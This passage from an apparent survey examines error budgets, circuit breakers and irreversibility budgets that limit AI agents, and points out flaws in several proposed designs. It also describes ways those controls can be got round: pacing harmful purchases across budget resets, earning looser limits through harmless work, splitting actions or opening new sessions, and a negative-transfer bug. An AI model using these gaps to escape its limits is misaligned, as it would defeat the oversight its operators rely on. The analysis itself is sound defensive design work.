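| 1 February | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 March | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 March | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 March | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The calendar rule permits all 20 failures. Under the 30-day rule, the agent exceeds its limit at the eleventh failure, but by 3 March its window contains no failures. As with the delivery robots, the rolling window prevents bursts without limiting the lifetime total.

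### Microsoft's draft specification

Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) is a draft specification that adapts error budgets to agents. By default, an agent should complete 99.5% of its tasks over 30 days. Other targets include choosing the right tool 99.9% of the time over a week and spending an average of no more than $0.50 per task.

When the budget runs out, the monitoring software can do one of four things:

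- send an alert
- halt new deployments of agents
- slow the agent down by limiting its requests
- cut the agent off

The default is only an alert, so the agent carries on as before unless someone acts on the message.

The stronger responses don't all suit agents. Halting deployments helps ordinary software because changes cause most outages, but *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can drift without any change to its code. Slowing an agent reduces the number of failures but not necessarily the percentage. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks at both full and half speed remains over a 0.5% budget. Cutting the agent off stops the failures, but then the operator gets no new evidence about whether it has improved.

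The specification also tracks the burn rate, which is how fast the agent is using its budget. A 30-day budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. The software issues a warning when the rate over the past 24 hours reaches 2, and a critical alert when it reaches 10.

However, the formula in the draft gives the wrong answer. In its worked example, an agent fails 5 of 100 tasks in an hour. The failure rate is 5% and the allowance is 0.5%, so the burn rate should be 10. The draft gets about 26 million because it first divides the 0.5% by the number of seconds in 30 days. With this formula, even one failure in a day of 100,000 tasks would give a burn rate of about 5,200 instead of 0.002 and set off the critical alert. Operators couldn't use the alert to monitor the budget, because it would go off after every failure.

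### Does the spent budget come back?

Under Microsoft's draft specification, old failures never stop counting against the budget, even though it uses a 30-day window. The software deletes the oldest events when its list of recent events is full, but this must not lower the recorded amount of budget spent. That figure, according to the draft, "tracks total historical consumption, not windowed consumption". The draft also defines no way to reset it, so the budget works like SquirrelInHell's lifetime allowance.

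A second mix-up makes that allowance tiny. The software adds 1 to the spent budget for each failure and compares the total with a budget of 0.005, so a single failure exhausts the budget. That is the right result in the draft's example, where the agent fails one task in ten, but the same would happen if it failed one in a million. If the operator had chosen to cut agents off when their budget ran out, the first failure would stop the agent until someone intervened.

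Microsoft's own code uses a different rule from the specification. Version 3.7.0 of *agentmesh*, a Rust version of the same toolkit, divides failures by total tasks within a rolling window, so failures stop counting against the budget once they leave the window. Under the specification, they carry over permanently.

The Rust version also has a gap. It rates an agent healthy if the agent did nothing during the window, because it finds no failures. An operator could switch off an agent that had failed half its tasks, wait 30 days and find its record clean, although nobody had fixed anything. To avoid this, the operator could require a supervised trial before returning the agent to full service.

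Microsoft's tutorial *Agent Reliability Engineering* is also confusing. It sets a 99.5% target and records 95 successes and 5 failures, which is ten times the permitted failure rate, yet its sample output reports that the budget has not run out. These are errors in a draft and its supporting material, and Microsoft can correct them, but they show how easily a team can adopt a reset or carry-over rule without noticing which one it has chosen.

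### The circuit breaker

An error budget reacts slowly, so the Microsoft specification adds a circuit breaker, which cuts off an agent that suddenly starts failing. The breaker keeps a count, starting at zero. Each failure adds 1 and each success subtracts 1, though the count can't go below zero. When it reaches 5, the breaker opens and rejects further calls to the agent.

If a database goes down and every task fails, the breaker opens after five tasks. But if an agent alternates between failure and success, the failure count never rises above 1. The agent can fail half its tasks, 100 times what a 99.5% target allows, without tripping the breaker.

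This is the running debt from machine learning, with each success cancelling one failure. It therefore tolerates a failure rate of up to about half, though a chance run of failures can still open the breaker. The table shows how many tasks an agent would attempt, on average, before the breaker opened if the agent's failures were independent.

| Share of tasks that fail | Average number of tasks before the breaker opens |
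|---|---|
| 50% | 30 |
| 30% | 286 |
| 20% | 2,265 |
| 10% | 83,030 |

An agent that fails 10% of its tasks fails at 20 times the rate a 0.5% budget allows, yet the breaker would usually take tens of thousands of tasks to trip. The breaker helps against a sudden breakdown but can't replace the budget.

Microsoft's Rust code avoids the alternating pattern by counting failures among a fixed number of recent calls. If the operator sets it to open at three failures in the last five calls, an agent that fails every other call trips it on the fifth. Successes no longer cancel failures, although they eventually push old failures out of the window.

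Under the specification, only a person can close the breaker, and doing so sets the count to zero. A reset is reasonable if the person has found and repaired the fault. If they have only restarted the agent, the breaker allows it another five failures in a row. The Microsoft tutorial shows an automatic alternative, in which the breaker waits 30 seconds and then lets one call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes, so an agent that fails half its tasks at random has an even chance of returning to service on its first trial.

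### Tying autonomy to the budget

A freeze or a cut-off applies all at once, whereas an operator could restrict an agent gradually as its budget runs down. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose this as part of a wider scheme for governing agents in companies. They define the budget as

B = (1 − target) × number of decisions

With a target of 99.5% and 10,000 decisions, the error budget B is 50 errors. The agent may gain autonomy while plenty of budget remains, but it must lose autonomy and move towards human review as the budget runs down. Once the budget is gone, the agent can't gain any more autonomy.

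The paper leaves the exact schedule open. A shop could, for example, let an agent approve refunds of up to $500 while more than half its error budget remains and up to $50 after that, then send every refund to a person once the budget runs out. Each failure would reduce what the agent could do next, so this is a mild form of carry-over. It also avoids a sudden jump from full service to a freeze.

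Telukunta and colleagues don't specify a window or say how an agent regains its budget, and their formula allows error cancellation. Suppose an agent has 60 failures in 10,000 decisions, 10 more than its budget allows. If it then makes 2,000 very easy decisions without a mistake, the budget rises to 60 and the overshoot disappears, even though the agent may be no better at the difficult decisions it got wrong. Human review can have a similar effect if reviewers catch the agent's mistakes and the company records those decisions as successes, because the agent then regains autonomy through the reviewers' work.

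Marín and Chaudhary take the opposite approach to recovery. In their design, the automatic controls may tighten an agent's limits or stop it, but may never loosen them. They worry that an attacker could manipulate the system into relaxing its limits. If a good record earned looser limits, for instance, an attacker could have an agent do months of harmless work and then use its wider powers for a theft. But when limits only tighten, restrictions caused by false alarms also accumulate, and an agent that performs well could end up doing almost nothing unless people regularly review its restrictions.

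### Little evidence from use

Companies use error budgets for ordinary software. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets for Stage Groups*, for example, describes budgets for the company's engineering groups, based on how many operations fail and how many perform adequately. This shows that teams can run such a system, but not that the same limits make agents safer.

None of the designs for agents has published results from use. The package accompanying Microsoft's specification is still a public preview. Microsoft's *Agent SRE* reports that it passes 1,257 software tests. These check that the code behaves as its programmers expected, but they can't show whether an alert or a cut-off prevents harm in a real company.

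Telukunta and colleagues say they have run mechanisms corresponding to each of their principles in large companies, but they give no data on tying autonomy to a budget. They also scored 35 publicly described agent deployments against their whole framework, and all 35 fell in the lowest band. These scores are little evidence about error budgets, because every deployment scored zero on a separate requirement to monitor how agents affect one another. They call for independent trials in several organisations.

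Marín and Chaudhary leave measurement to later work. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes a similar "autonomy budget" without experiments. It would limit an agent's spending, its risk and the human attention it needs. The risk would include whether the agent's actions can be reversed and how many systems they could affect.

### Which failures to count

A running total suits spending because one dollar lost does about as much harm as another. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) catalogues 63 incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. A typical danger is that an agent keeps retrying a failed step, for a few cents each time, until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. A limit on total spending would catch this even though each attempt costs too little to exceed a per-attempt limit. Khan selected cases where something had gone wrong, so the catalogue can't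 show how common such overruns are.

Failed tasks are harder to count, partly because agents correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without outside help from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop-computer tasks and 66 of 201 in web tasks. If an operator counted every error against the budget, more than half of the desktop errors counted would be ones the agents fixed themselves. Counting only failed tasks avoids this, but it can miss harm done during tasks that succeed, such as when an agent emails a contract to the wrong customer before sending it to the right one.

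The agent must also handle enough tasks that it rarely exhausts its budget by chance when it is meeting its target. Suppose an agent fails 0.25% of its tasks, half the rate that a 99.5% success target allows. If it handles 100 tasks a month, its budget is half a failure, so a single failure exhausts it. This will happen in about 22% of months even though the agent is better than its target. At 10,000 tasks a month, the same agent would average 25 failures against a budget of 50 and would almost never exhaust it.

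Even with plenty of tasks, the count can be badly misleading if some failures are much worse than others. Suppose each of those 10,000 monthly tasks carries a one in 100,000 chance that the agent deletes a customer's database. A deletion will happen about once every ten months on average, and it will use only 1 of the 50 permitted failures. Another agent that sends 51 slightly late replies will exceed its budget. Telukunta and colleagues use a formula with this weakness, since it counts policy breaches and cost overruns equally, although they suggest that managers also see the totals by type.

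A company could give severe failures more weight, so that a deletion counted as 1,000 late replies. This would trigger a stronger response, but only after the deletion. In a rolling window, the deletion would also stop counting after 30 days, whatever its weight. About 90% of months would pass without a deletion, so a month without one would be poor evidence that the agent was safe.

An error budget also can't easily express a limit of zero. The Microsoft specification sets a 100% target for obeying company policies, which leaves a budget of zero, and its rules treat a zero budget as exhausted before the agent has done anything. But the specification also has a separate incident system, which gives policy violations the highest severity and recommends alerting a person immediately and cutting the agent off, however much of its error budget remains.

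That can stop an agent from deleting a second database. To protect the first, the operator has to act in advance by requiring approval, keeping a backup that the agent can't reach, or deducting from the risk budget the irreversible loss that each action could cause.

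## Budgets for irreversible actions by groups of agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's irreversibility budget charges each action in advance for the loss it is likely to leave behind. In their example, a firm's fifty purchasing agents share a loss tolerance of $250,000 a day.

The agents usually buy at different times, so the total stays low. But if a supplier's price alert prompts all fifty to buy at once, they can commit the firm to more than a million dollars without any agent exceeding its $50,000 limit per order.

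The program that keeps the shared balance sets its charges cautiously. Suppose an agent wants to place a $20,000 order. On average, the firm would recover 75% of that and lose $5,000, but the program charges $10,400, an amount the loss would exceed only one time in twenty.

Unlike an error budget, this budget blocks any order that would exceed it, so if orders are charged correctly, there is no overshoot to forgive or deduct from the next period. The firm still has to decide when spent budget becomes available again.

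### Fifty agents, one balance

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation, with 300 runs for each setting. A trading day has 1,000 steps. The agents together propose about 25 ordinary orders a day, typically worth around $15,000 each, which use about 85% of the budget. For 50 steps, a price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to propose an order, which adds about 125 proposals.

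When only single orders were checked, the firm's exposure exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, exposure stayed within the tolerance in every run. It averaged only about $120,000 because the charges are higher than the actual losses. A total of $250,000 in charges covers about $480,000 of orders, and the firm loses about a quarter of the orders' value.

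| Number of agents | Average exposure with single checks | Average exposure with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the $250,000 tolerance | $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | $120,000 |

With a thousand agents, exposure reached 48 times the tolerance, mostly because the simulation multiplied the number of agents by twenty and kept the tolerance the same. A real firm with a thousand agents would probably tighten each one's limit, but limits strict enough for the worst day would stop ordinary work. Even with fifty agents, splitting the budget equally gives each one $5,000 a day, less than the $7,800 charge for a typical order.

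Waiting for losses to appear doesn't work well either. In one test, the simulation stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the tolerance. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were visible immediately, but at 2.2 times when they took 50 steps to appear, which is almost as bad as having no shared control.

The case for a shared budget depends on agents acting together. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. Agents given the same task took the same kinds of external action far more often than they would by chance. Test tasks often call for a particular action, so this is weaker evidence about a purchasing department, where each agent buys different goods.

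### When the charges are wrong

The program limits total charges, which is the same as limiting losses only if the charges are accurate. When charges were half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance. When they were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. A manager will soon notice refused orders but won't notice that charges are too low until losses occur. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

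The program also needs the correct type for each action it counts against the budget. When it treated final payments as refundable, 77% of runs exceeded the budget. In the proposed design, a trusted register identifies each action from the tool and the type of request, so agents can't label their own actions. If the register can't identify an action, the program counts it at the highest rate that might apply.

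This sorting is worth the effort when actions differ a lot. With sorting and correct charges, agents completed 1.8 times as much business by value as they did under a limit on the face value of their orders. The advantage over simpler limits shrank to 1.2 times as the types of order became more alike.

Errors are hardest to fix when losses rise together. A price alert that makes every agent buy may also make every order harder to cancel. In one test, average recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the burst of buying, so a $20,000 order cost the firm $15,000 on average, but the budget was charged only $10,400. The firm exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while its recorded balance stayed within budget.

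The program can raise its charges when it detects a burst, but it has to do so almost immediately. With a five-step delay, 39% of runs still exceeded the budget, and a ten-step delay was no better than never reacting. During the burst the agents propose about 2.5 orders per step, so ten steps of orders at the old charges can use most of a day's budget.

These are real overshoots, and the firm discovers them only when the bills arrive. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would use the bills to correct future charges, without requiring the firm to repay the overshoot. That is reasonable for money already lost. But the firm should also correct the charges for any orders still open and keep those charges on the balance, because the orders can still cause losses.

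### Refilling by time

The budget has to refill at some point, or the agents would eventually stop for good. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave the timing to whoever sets the budget. They expect short windows to limit bursts and longer ones to limit slow build-ups.

One test paced a series of harmful purchases over three windows. When the budget reset at the start of each window, 72% of the series went through. The program enforced the limit correctly every time, but each reset erased the record of how much of the budget the series had already used.

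Ordinary purchases can build up in the same way. A fully spent daily budget leaves about $120,000 of lasting loss, so three such days leave $360,000. The reset is harmless if the firm can absorb $250,000 each day out of its revenue, but if $250,000 is the most it can afford to have outstanding at any time, the firm has gone well over its limit while complying every day.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the obvious remedy, a single flat budget of 1.5 times the tolerance ($375,000) for the whole period. They report that it either stopped work or changed nothing.

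The simulation's other figures suggest how both could happen. Charges for ordinary orders come to about $212,500 per window, or $637,500 over three. A budget of $375,000 would run out before the end of the second window, and the agents would then stop buying. But if the firm counted the losses that actually remained, three fully spent windows would total about $360,000, which is under the limit.

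Changing the size of the longer budget would help only a little. It would have to be above the $637,500 that ordinary orders need, or it would stop ordinary work, and below the $750,000 that three daily budgets already allow, or it would have no effect. A budget of $675,000 would leave room for $37,500 of other purchases instead of $112,500. But ordinary demand varies by chance by roughly $70,000 over three windows, so a budget this tight would often stop legitimate orders.

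The longer budget fails here because ordinary work already uses 85% of the daily one. In a quieter firm, where ordinary orders used 30% of the daily budget, those orders would take $225,000 over three daily windows. A flat budget of $375,000 for the same period would leave $150,000 for everything else, compared with $525,000 under daily resets. The firm could apply both limits, as California does with its points for drivers, and use the daily one to catch sudden bursts.

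### Ordinary work after a burst

Even with a daily reset, a burst can use up the budget by mid-morning. In the simulation, the program approved every ordinary order placed before the burst and 14% of the burst. Once the budget was gone, it refused ordinary orders for the rest of the window, although they were no riskier than those it had approved earlier.

A larger budget postpones this but makes losses more likely to exceed the tolerance. With a budget of twice the tolerance, 33% of runs did so. The average loss after $500,000 in charges is about $240,000, so a slightly unlucky day can push the loss past the $250,000 tolerance. Separate budgets for different workflows (sets of agents working on one job) worked better. When one workflow ran out of control, another completed only 48% of its work under a single shared budget, but 89% with a sub-budget of 60% of the total.

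The firm can also let a designated authority approve a limited number of orders as exceptions after the budget runs out. Each exception goes on a separate record, and the ordinary budget stays at zero until the next window. With up to 50 approvals per window, 93% of ordinary work after the burst went ahead, and the exceptions added $75,000 in recorded exposure.

Adding the $120,000 from the ordinary budget brings the total to $195,000, which is still within the tolerance. But the study counts a run as over the limit only if unapproved exposure exceeds $250,000, so approvals can never cause an overshoot by this measure. If the authority used all 50 approvals on $15,000 orders, the expected loss would be about $190,000 and the total would exceed $300,000. A firm that cares about the total should therefore limit the dollar value of approvals as well as their number.

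Approving exceptions is still more selective than an early reset. A reset at noon would give every agent new budget, including any still buying because of the alert, whereas an approval releases one order that someone has had a chance to examine. How much safer approval is depends on how carefully that person examines the order, which the simulation doesn't measure.

### Refilling by approval

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) goes further and proposes a budget for military AI agents that doesn't refill with time. Each action has an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. A database lookup scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. When the running total reaches a limit the commander has set for the mission, the agent must pause until a human re-authorises it.

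Groups of agents also have a collective limit. In Sahoo's worked example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5.0 each and share a limit of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group has to stop if five drones use their full budgets, or if all eight use a little over 3 each.

The agents may have to stop taking irreversible actions much sooner than these numbers suggest. Sahoo also rates human control of the drones by the lowest of six measures, one of which is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. When the rating falls below 0.6, the drones may take only reversible actions. A drone with a budget of 5.0 would therefore have to stop taking irreversible actions after using just over 2.0, and could resume them only if the commander replenished the budget.

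The worked example also contains an unexplained refill. After 33 minutes, 71% of the budget remains. Twelve minutes later, the control rating is 0.86. The rating is the lowest of six measures, including the remaining budget, so at least 86% of the budget must remain. But consumption can only rise under Sahoo's formula, and the mission account describes a routine check-in with no replenishment. This is a small slip in an invented scenario, but if a check-in in a real mission restored the budget without anyone deciding to do so, the budget would again refill with time rather than by approval.

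Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think a simple sum with human re-authorisation suits agents that act rarely and under close supervision, but not large fleets. When losses rise together, a sum of fixed scores has the same weakness as their own charges. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026), which proposes a budget of computing cost and remaining risk for each session, ranks human approval as the most effective safeguard but puts the delay at minutes or hours. A manager who spent two minutes on each of the 125 orders in the simulated burst would need more than four hours. Sahoo also lists the burden on operators as a limitation, but reports no experiments on how well they would cope.

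A weakness of refilling a budget by time is that it refills even if no one has looked into what used it up. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Does Not Compose* that someone can wait out a risk score that fades with time, while a score that never fades needs an explicit clearance procedure.

A firm can use different rules for different actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems, limits how many changes an agent may make per period. If the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, a circuit breaker stops it and passes the problem to a person. Agents can't delete anything in the live system, however much budget they have left.

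In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026), Sachin Malhotra of Anthropic proposes a similar division. Malhotra recommends limits that replenish, along with tools whose mistakes are obvious and easy to correct. Emergency actions whose mistakes could go unnoticed would require a human. The purchasing firm could likewise let its budget for easily cancelled orders refill every morning, but count a signed contract against the budget until the obligation ends or a manager accepts the remaining risk.

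### A new budget for each task

Some budgets refill whenever an agent starts a new task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each workflow a single budget, where a workflow is the series of steps one agent takes towards a result. Before each step, the method generates several possible outcomes and estimates the harm from the worst ones, giving the most weight to the most harmful. It then compares this estimate with the remaining budget.

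Suppose the budget is 20, close to the value that worked best in tests of the method, and the next step has an estimated worst-case cost of 10. At the start of the workflow, the agent may take that step. If earlier steps have used 12, only 8 remains, and the method rejects it. The agent then looks for an alternative. If several attempts fail (three, for example), it gives a safe standard reply and the workflow ends. The agent may take a step that would use exactly what remains, but the workflow then ends.

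This is carry-over within a workflow, since one risky step leaves less of the budget for the rest and later safe steps don't restore it. It seems to help. In one set of tests on four language models, attacks on the agents succeeded 45% of the time with the full method and 86% of the time without the budget. But removing the budget also removed the rule that rejects risky steps, so much of the difference may come from having any limit. When Pan and colleagues kept the budget but ignored how each step affects later ones, attacks succeeded 57% of the time, which suggests that looking at the whole sequence adds a smaller but still useful gain. Very small budgets made the agents safer but also blocked more harmless steps.

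If each workflow has its own budget, the next workflow starts with a full one, so an agent that handles ten tasks a day gets ten budgets. Similarly, an AI company with a limit per release gets a new allowance with every model. That may be acceptable if the tasks are unrelated and their harms are small. A per-workflow budget wouldn't have helped the purchasing firm, because each of the fifty agents could have stayed within its own budget.

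A risk score for a single task can also let safe steps offset risky ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) calculates a risk score for each task to set insurance premiums and decide when a person should review an action. Part of the score is the average risk of the agent's actions, so harmless lookups can offset the risk of a deletion. The rest depends on the riskiest actions, which limits this offsetting but doesn't remove it.

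Hao-Hsuan Chen, who studies insurance, rules out such credits in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Chen charges each action for the risk it adds compared with a safe alternative, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. An action that reduces risk incurs no charge, but it doesn't restore any budget.

The budget also doesn't recover when an action turns out well. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, sets aside a cautious amount for each action. If the loss is smaller, Chen uses the difference as evidence for setting later charges instead of returning it immediately. A good record could then lower the charges for future actions without increasing the agent's current budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do return budget when an agent cancels an order, but only because the exposure has gone.

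A budget per task also depends on what counts as a new task. Chen proves that splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't reduce the total charge if all the parts count against the same budget. The proof doesn't cover an operator that opens a new session or moves the work to another agent. For these cases, Chen proposes adding up everything under one owner's control over a rolling window, so that starting again doesn't produce a new allowance.

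*Concordat* (2026) describes software that applies this principle when one agent delegates to another. If an agent with $100 to spend gives another $30, it has $70 left, much as SquirrelInHell's builders had to give new AIs part of their own risk allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could transfer −$30 to another and end up with $130. The next version fixed this.
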